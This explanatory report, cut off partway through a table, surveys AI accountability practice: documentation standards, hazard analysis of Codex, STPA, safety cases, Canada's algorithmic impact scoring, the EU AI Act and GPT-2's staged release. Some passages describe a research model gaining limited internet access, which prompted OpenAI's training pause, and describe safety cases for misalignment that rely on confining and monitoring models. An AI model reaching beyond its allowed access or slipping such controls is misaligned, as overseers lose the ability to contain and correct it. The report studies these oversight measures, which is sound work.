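Both clients are fictional, so the paper explains what an audit would produce but can't show whether a real company would act on it. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management. They also don't settle how close to equal a system's error rates must be for it to be good enough, a question engineers kept asking ethics staff.

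### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Two of the documents that auditors collect were recent inventions. An electronic component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. In 2018 Gebru and six colleagues proposed a similar datasheet for each training dataset. The dataset's creators explain in prose why they made it, what it contains, how they obtained the data, whether the people in it consented, which uses they advise against and who will maintain it.

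Model cards, which Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed in 2019, describe a trained model. A card lists the model's intended uses, the conditions under which it was tested, and its accuracy for different groups. If Microsoft had published a full model card for its face software in 2017, customers could have seen the software's error rate for darker-skinned women.

In August 2018, IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet, a document for AI services based on a practice from product safety. Manufacturers in many industries issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, which states that a product meets a particular standard. A FactSheet covers a whole service, which may combine several models, and records its purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The analogy was imperfect because AI services had hardly any standards to meet.

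Developers often fill in model cards selectively. In a study published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers completed the section on training most reliably. They most often skipped the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, some of which a cautious user would want to read first.

Large companies have become less forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 major developers disclosed 100 pieces of information about their leading models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

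Companies disclosed least about training data (the subject of a datasheet), computing power, and how people use the finished models. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

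Changes to the index may explain some of the fall. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, added companies and gathered the information themselves for six firms. But most of the companies in both editions lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and the French company Mistral, which lost 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, reported the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

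The index measures public disclosure, so a firm with a low score might still keep excellent internal records. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank can refuse to buy software without proper documentation, but few people ask for a datasheet before using a chatbot.

### OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex

In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a language model further trained on public computer code, which could write short programs from descriptions in ordinary English. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI had used to assess Codex's risks. Heidy Khlaaf, one of the paper's two main authors, is a safety engineer.

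Engineers usually know what a machine can do before they ask what might go wrong with it. Codex's abilities were unknown, so the team tested them first. Codex handled two or three related variables, struggled with four or more, and performed badly on programs that run several processes at once.

The team then looked for hazards from six sources: how people might use the model, alignment (how far its behaviour matches what the user intended), product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. It graded each hazard on scales adapted from a US Defense Department standard. The usual severity grades did not cover all the harms a language model might cause, so the team added manipulation, radicalisation, discrimination and errors of judgement that damage people's lives. "Critical" harm, for example, includes serious mistakes that affect many people.

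The team had too little data to multiply probabilities by losses, so it used a grid. The grid also avoids a problem with the risk priority number, whose arithmetic can give a catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance.

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
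| Major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| Minor | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Khlaaf and colleagues give three sample hazards. In one, Codex writes biased code, such as a program that assumes everyone is male or female. In another, it responds to a programmer's buggy code by adding more bugs, which could leave the finished software open to attack. The team rated these two hazards critical and probable, which put them in the "stop" part of the grid. It then listed controls, including filters and documentation warnings for the biased code and security checks for the bugs. With the controls in place, it lowered both hazards from "probable" to "occasional", so senior managers could choose to accept them.

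In each case, one square on the grid separated stopping from possibly going ahead. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it is "still an open question" how much each control reduces a risk. A grid prevents some bad arithmetic, but it doesn't improve the estimates, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to make optimistic ones.

The other sample hazard was that Codex might help someone build a weapon. The team rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not program well enough, and warned that the risk might grow as the model improved. The team also lowered the severity from catastrophic to major because of controls such as a limit on how many requests a user could make. The lower severity rating is hard to follow, since such a limit might delay a weapon but would not make it less deadly.

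The team also listed lost programming jobs among the most pressing hazards, along with users trusting the model so much that they stop checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". It concluded that developers should keep testing a model throughout its life and include lawyers and policy specialists in the assessment. Other researchers were compiling broader lists of the risks of language models at about the same time.

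### When every part works

FMEA starts from failures in a component or a step. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also covers accidents that happen when every part works as designed. For the hospital's dose calculator, an STPA analysis would go roughly like this.

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death from an overdose.
2. Draw the whole arrangement, with the instructions that pass between people and machines and the information that comes back. The doctor prescribes, the program calculates, the pharmacist approves, the nurse gives the drug, and the laboratory reports the patient's test results.
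3. Take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or not long enough.
4. Work out what could lead to each of these.

Suppose the pharmacist approves a dose an hour before the laboratory reports that the patient's kidneys are failing. The program calculates the dose correctly, the pharmacist checks it correctly and the laboratory reports on time, but the patient still gets too much of the drug. The hospital could prevent this by holding approvals until outstanding results arrive, but not by making the program more accurate.

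Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people who assess social and ethical risks at six companies, most of them large, what they thought of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees strongly agreed that either method would bring some order to their work. Many thought FMEA ignored a product's social setting unless the analyst already understood it. They liked the way STPA begins with people and what they could lose, but some doubted that a diagram of instructions and feedback could represent a society. STPA would also require more training. One product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person.

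The interviewees, none of whom was an expert in safety engineering, were giving first impressions after about five minutes' explanation of each method, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as the examples. The study is decent evidence of the obstacles to using the methods, but it can't show whether they would catch problems that companies now miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) offers some evidence that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may overlook. Mylius also notes that the companies with the most advanced models do not describe in detail any structured method of finding hazards.

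### What the methods take for granted

Both methods work best when the product has a clear purpose. A language model may have thousands of uses, many of which its makers never thought of, and an analysis of one use may not hold for another. Listing the model's functions is also hard. A research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model spreads its functions through the whole network, so that "the boundaries are not there anymore".

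A search for failures can also miss harm that the designer knew about and accepted. Raji and colleagues compare such harm to the air pollution from a power station that runs reliably. FMEA could help a company reduce the errors of software that sorts faces into male and female, but Rismani and colleagues point out that it would not settle whether anyone should automate the sorting at all. STPA comes closer to addressing that question because it starts from losses, but somebody still has to decide whose losses count. Impact assessments address that decision more directly.

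The frequency of harm from AI is also hard to estimate. Aircraft engineers design critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, and they have decades of flights to learn from. Another interviewee said of future social risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". The biologists at Asilomar had the same difficulty, but they could keep the organism in a sealed room while they learned more.

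Feakins, Habli and Morgan are a doctoral researcher, a safety specialist and a lawyer at the University of York. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they argue that many safety engineering methods can be applied to advanced AI. Engineers already accept reasoned judgement where they have no figures, and have begun to count some psychological harm as well as physical injury. The three concede that mathematical proofs of correctness will probably not work for large neural networks, and that nobody has settled which hazards an AI company should have to consider.

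They also recommend the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The booth's owner would have to spend $500 to prevent a leak of children's photographs, but probably would not have to spend $50 million to make a rare leak slightly rarer.

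The principle helps less with the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model could end humanity, the severity would appear to be infinite, and multiplying it by even a negligible probability still gives infinity. They think the principle eases this problem. But if the possible loss has no limit, no precaution is out of proportion to it, and the principle seems to forbid the model altogether.

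### Safety cases

Above all, Feakins and colleagues want AI companies to properly borrow the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators formally introduced it for the nuclear industry in 1965. The developer divides a broad claim, such as "this model will not help anybody make a nerve agent", into narrower claims, then gives evidence for each one and explains why the evidence is good enough. An FMEA can supply part of the evidence.

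Safety cases suit AI better than fixed rules in one respect, because the developer has to argue that its own system is safe instead of meeting a standard written for a different one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future regulations. The UK's AI Security Institute took up the subject the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

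Feakins and colleagues complain that most of this work starts too late. In a typical AI safety case, a company argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problems. An aircraft is safe to fly because its makers made thousands of careful decisions while designing and building it, and the test flights are only part of the evidence. An AI company could likewise explain what it left out of the training data and why, how it trained the model, and what it will do if a problem appears after release.

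A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the document "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks that safety cases for AI make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development, but people can mistake a bad one for a good one, as they did with the Nimrod's.

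AI companies have begun to write safety cases. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a report in which the company argued that the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models was very low. Reviewers disputed some details but agreed with the conclusion, and Anthropic promised similar reports for all future models that advance the state of the art.

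OpenAI has extended the idea to training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any such training run for its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

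卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press summary of OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes the procedure. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

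This answers much of the York researchers' complaint, since the argument has to exist before and during training. The dissent report is a sensible precaution against another failure like Nimrod, because it makes one person responsible for doubting the conclusion. Google's published account of its reviews describes no such role. The leaders with a veto are still employees, as on the older review boards. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the documentation, and OpenAI has promised to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents. According to 卜, the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release.

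## Impact assessments for AI systems and AI research

An impact assessment describes how a project may affect people, so that decision-makers can consider those effects before they decide. Unlike most hazard analysis, it starts with the people who may be affected, and it includes harm from projects that work as planned. Governments required such assessments for dams, motorways and databases long before researchers proposed them for algorithms in 2018. Experience with those earlier assessments suggests that they do little unless someone outside the project reads them and has the power to respond.

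### Dams and databases

Since January 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must describe the likely damage, including any it can't avoid, and compare the project with alternatives. Under later rules, agencies published drafts and answered public comments. Opponents could sue over an inadequate statement, and judges halted projects until agencies had fixed it. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids only uninformed decisions, so a judge can't block a dam merely because the statement predicts harm.

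Legislators who adapted impact assessments to privacy gave them fewer readers. Under a 2002 American law, a federal agency must assess the privacy effects of a new system that collects personal information, but the main reviewer is the agency's own chief information officer. A privacy group sued in 2018 over the assessment for a planned census question on citizenship, and in 2019 an appeals court ruled that the group had not shown the kind of injury it needed to bring the case. Under the European Union's data-protection regulation, an organisation that finds a high risk it can't reduce must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, and the regulator can forbid the processing. The organisation does not have to publish its assessment.

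### The AI Now proposal

The AI Now Institute wanted assessments of government algorithms to reach a wider audience. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz et al., 2018) set out a five-stage process for public agencies.

1. The agency reviews a system before buying it, while it can still decline.
2. It tells the public which automated systems it has or plans to get, and publishes its own assessment of them.
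3. The public comments, and the agency responds.
4. People who think the agency has ignored a serious problem can challenge it.
5. The agency repeats the assessment at intervals, because systems and their uses change.

The proposal also gave outside researchers a way to examine the systems. The Institute for the Future of Work summarized its purpose as letting affected communities decide "where – or if –" the use of a system was acceptable. This is close to the environmental model but adds the possibility of refusing a system altogether. The proposal's weakness was that agencies would still write the first draft, often about software whose workings the supplier claimed as a trade secret.

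The AI Now Institute urged New York City to adopt impact assessments when the city was about to appoint a task force on automated decisions. The task force reported in November 2019, after some members had complained that the city stalled at the second stage of the assessment process by not telling them which systems its agencies used.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government launched a compulsory impact assessment in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The requirement applies to any system that makes or supports an official decision about a person or business, including systems that follow rules written by staff, without machine learning. The department that wants the system fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result.

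The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk. Answers add points to a "raw impact score". The last column below gives invented scores for a program that recommends which disability benefit claims to refuse.

| Area | Questions | Most points possible | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons, public scrutiny, disadvantaged groups | 10 | 22 | 12 |
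| System: who built it, who answers for it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm: secrecy, how hard it is to explain | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision: the kind of service | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact: rights, health, money, environment, how long effects last | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data: personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

Another 41 questions cover precautions, such as consulting people, keeping records and letting claimants appeal. They produce a "mitigation score" of up to 77. If the department gets at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. The 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these duties to the levels.

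| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice | None | In plain language | Also a description of how the system works and its training data | As Level III |
| Explanation | General, on a website | To each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
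| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | By a person | By a person |
| Training | None | Documentation | Courses | Repeated courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, the department also had to analyse how the system would affect people of different genders and other groups. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing and make senior officials more accountable. The type of expert review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the level.

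### How an answer moves the level

The disability program has a raw score of 92, which is 54 per cent of 169, so it starts at Level III. Suppose the department has 60 points for precautions. That is 78 per cent of 77, just too low for the deduction. It then finds two more points, perhaps by setting up a way for staff to send in comments and recording which official is authorised to decide. With 62 points it has passed 80 per cent, and the sum becomes

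92 × 0.85 = 78.2

78.2 / 169 = 46%.

The program has dropped to Level II, where the 2023 duties no longer require a person to make the final decision. Two points for better paperwork could therefore mean that no official looks at a disabled person's claim before it is refused. The same can happen with any system whose raw score is between 86 and 99. The deduction does not change the level of systems further from the boundary. In one case published by the Government of Canada, under an older edition of the form, the deduction cut the score from 54 to 46, and the system was at Level II either way.

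A department fills in the form twice, once at the design stage and again before launch. In the first round, it earns points for precautions it plans to take. The second round should catch any that it didn't take. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should pick the option with the fewest points. A department that has never looked into a risk can therefore score lower than one that has looked and found it, whereas a cautious rule would score it higher.

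One real system was close to a boundary. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* of Employment and Social Development Canada cover a model that sorts old claims for unemployment benefit. New information about a claim can require an officer to recalculate the payment, and about 300,000 such cases arise each year. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the payment, and the department can close the cases with no predicted change.

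The department gave the model 30 of a possible 126 points on the Secretariat's older edition of the form. This was 24 per cent, or Level I. The department answered "no" when asked whether the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added no points. The immigration department answered "yes" to that question in another assessment using the same version of the form, which added four points. Four more points would have raised the benefits model's score to 34, or 27 per cent, which is Level II. At that level, an expert would have had to review the model, and the department would have had to tell claimants about it.

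The department could defend its answers because the model dealt only with terminated or dormant claims, staff checked a random sample by hand, and an officer would redo the calculation for anyone who asked about a file. But claimants who don't know that a program has closed their file have little reason to ask, and at Level I nobody had to tell them. The department described the worst case as the model wrongly marking a claimant who qualified for more money as "no change", but rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact".

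Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) also interpreted the questions conveniently. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work permit applications and automatically confirm that the simplest ones are eligible. Staff wrote that the stakes were very high, but chose "little to no impact" for rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment. They reasoned that the tools could only approve applications. But the questions are about the impact of the decision, and a work permit decision can determine where someone lives. The tools received 52 points and a Level II rating.

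Experts are supposed to catch such answers for systems rated Level II or higher. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the form first and continue only after the department has dealt with any discrepancy. The department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review. Level I systems have no reviewer, so if a department scores its own system low enough, no reviewer checks that score.

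### What visa applicants saw

Because the forms are published, outsiders have been able to check them against people's experiences. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment of another IRCC tool, which sorts visitor visa applications from abroad, with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. The assessment puts the tool at Level II and, again, rates its effect on rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 questions about risk call for a long answer.

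The National Research Council reviewed the tool and praised the simplicity of its decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of branching questions. It also recommended trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Applicants benefited little from this explainability. On Reddit, they guessed at how much money to show in the bank and whether an American visa would speed things up. One person wrote that an officer had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others were waiting for parents to visit before a birth, or might lose a job offer.

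This is weak evidence against the tool. Only about 5 per cent of the posts came from groups specifically about visitor visas, people with complaints are more likely to post, and officers make every refusal. Few applicants mentioned an algorithm. The study is better evidence of a gap in the form. A tool that speeds up simple cases may leave other applicants waiting longer, and a department that considers only wrongful refusals will miss this delay. The form has since improved on this point. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) include a question on whether people could suffer because the system is not used on them.

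Compliance was slow at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later reported only 18. In November 2025 the government listed more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The list includes experiments and tools that make no decisions about people, so most of the systems may not need an assessment, but the gap between 18 assessments and more than 400 systems is large enough to deserve an explanation.

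The directive applies to federal departments, not companies. A bill that would have regulated companies' AI died when Canada's Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a bill in 2019 that would require large companies to assess their algorithms. They have reintroduced it several times, but it has not passed.

### Microsoft's template

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, whose second version came out in June 2022, divides the company's six principles into 17 goals, each with requirements for the team building a product. The first goal is an impact assessment. Microsoft tells teams to complete it early, typically while defining the product's purpose, and then to go through it with reviewers.

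Microsoft (2022) also released the blank impact assessment form. A team lists each intended use, the people it could affect, and the benefits and harms for each group. The team also describes the system's limits, the consequences of failure and possible misuse. Near the end, the team copies the harms into a table, matches each one to a goal in the Standard and describes how it will address that harm.

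A 2020 study found that speech software from five large companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors with black speakers as with white ones. A team that lists this harm would match it to the goal on quality of service, which requires the team to identify the groups that might get worse results, measure the errors for each group, set targets, and warn customers about any group for which the product may fall short. For software that reads emotions from faces, the relevant goal would be "Fit for Purpose", which requires evidence that the system can do what it is supposed to do. Microsoft (2022) applied that goal to every system that claims to infer emotions, and withdrew emotion recognition from its public face service.

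Microsoft's process is better than Canada's scoring in one respect, because each harm leads to a specific task instead of being added into a total. Engineers who kept asking ethics staff what score they had to reach also get a partial answer, which is that they must choose a target and write it down. But the team decides which harms to list, and other Microsoft employees review the list. Microsoft publishes the blank form but not the completed ones, so outsiders can't examine them as Das and colleagues examined IRCC's. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a later form for engineers that still uses the 2022 Standard, warns that an assessment "cannot certify or attest to the complete safety or fairness" of a system.

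### Asking the researchers

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, good and bad. Researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that the question did not apply. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions for that reason.

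*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) identifies themes in a sample of 300 statements. Some themes concern how the statements were written, including whether they predicted good or bad consequences, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Others concern the subject, such as bias, privacy, jobs or the environment, and a last group covers suggestions for preventing harm. Specificity matters most to anyone hoping to use the statements. Readers can guard against a specific risk, such as "this method could identify a protester from a blurred photograph", but they can do little with "this method could be misused", which is true of nearly everything.

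Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. They looked at how far authors engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits, and drew lessons about incentives, guidance and openness. Authors had an incentive to be bland, because describing a serious danger gave reviewers a reason to worry about the paper and writing two bland sentences carried almost no risk. Both studies analysed what authors wrote, so they can't show whether writing the statements changed anyone's research.

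NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about the paper's limits and data, whether others could repeat the work, and whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. They can answer "no" if they explain why. The organisers hoped to make the question of harm part of ordinary good practice and give authors clearer instructions. A checklist is easier to fill in and review, but Raji and colleagues had warned that people answer yes-or-no questions without thinking. Later readers also have much less to study in a ticked box than in a paragraph, even a bad one.

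Both versions came too late to change much, because researchers had already done the work. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, begun in 2020, assessed projects at the funding stage instead. Applicants for certain AI grants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. After the funder chose the proposals it wanted to support, a panel of academics from several disciplines read the statements, asked questions and sometimes asked researchers to revise their plans. The funder released the money only after the panel had finished.

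Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, described its first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The panel considered 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, dual use, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford later extended the scheme to other grant programmes.

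These results are encouraging, but they come from researchers judging a process that had just led to their funding, in a small programme at one rich university, with no comparison group. Still, the design has a clear advantage over the conference's, because researchers can change a plan more easily than a finished paper and have to satisfy reviewers who can ask follow-up questions. It also requires academics to read and discuss each proposal, and it would be hard to find enough of their time for the thousands of papers that NeurIPS receives.

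### From questions to risk classes

European officials also began with a list of questions. In July 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published an assessment list for "trustworthy AI". It had seven headings, from human oversight to accountability, most of which also appeared in the companies' principles. Organisations could use the list to learn about their systems, but it produced no score and imposed no duties, and its use remains voluntary.

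The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act listed uses of AI in four risk classes, rather than leaving open how risky a system is.

- It banned a few uses outright, including the scoring of citizens by public authorities.
- High-risk uses included choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and examining visa applications. Their makers would have to manage risks, control the quality of data, keep records and allow for human oversight.
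- For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty was to tell people what they were dealing with.
- Everything else was free of new duties.

A visa tool is high-risk because of its purpose, however its owners rate its impact, so a department could not justify a lower rating the way IRCC did. Classifying systems by purpose is also rigid. The draft did not suit language models with thousands of uses, and legislators had to add separate rules for them. They also restored some self-assessment. Under the final Act, the maker of a system on the high-risk list can argue that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and is therefore not high-risk, provided that the maker documents the argument and registers the system. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. Makers of most high-risk systems on the list also certify their own compliance.

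The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. According to the Council of the EU, the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the type of system. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The text in *AI Act Documents* also allows some requirements to be limited where other EU law on a product protects people at least as well. By that timetable, the high-risk rules will start to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them.

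In the United States, Congress asked NIST, the national standards institute, to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST circulated two drafts in 2022 and published version 1.0 in January 2023. The framework does not sort systems into risk classes. It has four parts, in which an organisation assigns responsibility ("govern"), works out what a system is for and whom it may affect ("map"), tests it ("measure"), and decides what to do about the risks ("manage"). NIST leaves it to the organisation or its regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

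NIST's framework is still voluntary, but it has gained some legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that finds and fixes its own violation, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar standard. In July 2025 the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. A future edition could therefore leave out harms that companies are supposed to look for under the first.

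### Who decides what counts as an impact

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf and four colleagues, makes the more basic criticism that the impacts in an assessment only stand in for the harms people suffer. An assessor usually records an impact because somebody can measure it. An airport's assessment may report average noise in decibels, while the neighbours complain that they can't sleep. Whoever chooses the measure decides which complaints will count, and with algorithms that is generally the organisation that wants to use the system. The summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) concludes that the impacts assessed should match people's actual harms as closely as possible, and that somebody must be able to compel changes.

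IRCC's forms fit the criticism well. The department chose to count wrongful refusals by its tools, found that there could be none, and reported hardly any impact, all without having to give a false answer. A defender could reply that every assessment needs some measure and must leave things out, and that the people who built a system usually know most about it. A standard form also lets outsiders compare departments. These are good reasons for the organisation to write the first draft, but they don't explain why it should also decide what the final version says.

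*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) discusses proposals for a government agency to oversee impact assessments. Organisations would submit their assessments to the agency, which would require them to consult the public and make design changes that would reduce harms. It would also publish parts of the assessments. The paper is less favourable to relying on outside audits. It describes this reliance as a possible symptom of missing accountability, because an outside auditor like Buolamwini can embarrass a company but can't order it to do anything.

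Canada could also make smaller fixes to its form, such as giving unknown answers the highest score, letting somebody other than the department choose the reviewers, and having a person spot-check Level I forms. The revised questionnaire already asks whether a department consulted the people the system will affect most and requires a reason if it did not, but the department can still answer "no" and proceed.

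Strong outside review takes time. The White House Council on Environmental Quality calculated in 2020 that environmental impact statements had taken four and a half years on average. A dam may last a century, but companies would replace most AI models long before such a review ended. An agency reviewing AI systems would have to work much faster or reserve full reviews for the few systems that could do the most damage.

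The EU's AI Act requires a modest form of impact assessment. Public bodies, along with banks and insurers for certain uses, will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and notify a regulator of the results. They won't need the regulator's approval, and under the amended timetable the duty begins in December 2027.

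## Assessing and releasing language models, 2018 to 2022

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It has so many uses that it is hard to analyze its hazards or list every use in an impact assessment. From 2018, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities therefore tried to assess the model itself. They also began to argue over whether to publish it, because nobody can take back the copies after publication.

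### Lessons from hackers and biologists

In February 2017 a workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism. It led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors. The report covered only deliberate harm using technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and left out accidents and mass unemployment.

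Brundage and colleagues worried mainly that AI would reduce the labor needed to carry out attacks. A criminal who wants to trick a particular person into revealing a password has to research the victim and write a convincing message, which is hard to do well for many people. Software that did the research and writing would let him send convincing messages to many more victims. The researchers expected AI to reduce labor in similar ways for physical attacks with drones and for political propaganda.

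Because AI is dual use, Brundage and colleagues looked for advice in fields with longer experience of such technology. They took two practices from computer security. In red teaming, people attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. In responsible disclosure, someone who discovers a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Biologists had been debating gain-of-function research, which makes an organism more dangerous in order to understand a threat, and how much of it to publish. Brundage and colleagues recommended that debate as a model of healthy discussion, but did not endorse any particular rule from it.

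The comparison with computer security is imperfect. Once a software company fixes a flaw, publishing the details does much less harm. No one can fix people's willingness to believe a well-written lie in the same way, so a laboratory that delays publishing a text generator has no obvious time to stop waiting. Brundage and colleagues listed the AI equivalent of "patching" as an open question.

Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that publication is a matter of degree. A laboratory can describe its result vaguely, publish an outline of the method, or release the finished model with instructions, and each step reduces the skill needed to copy the work. Under another option, "central access licensing", customers use a model on its owner's computers without getting a copy, so the owner can limit the speed of use and forbid harmful applications. Some people at the workshop thought the resulting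 concentration of power would be the biggest danger. Brundage and colleagues also warned that nobody should use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. A year later, critics were questioning OpenAI's motives for withholding a model.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or numerical weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in fairly coherent English, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half its outputs were reasonable on subjects common in its training data.

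OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse, so it published only a version about 8 per cent of the full model's size and withheld the training data and training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected other laboratories to be able to copy the model, and hoped to gain time for a discussion about publishing. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement.

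In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch for misuse before publishing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
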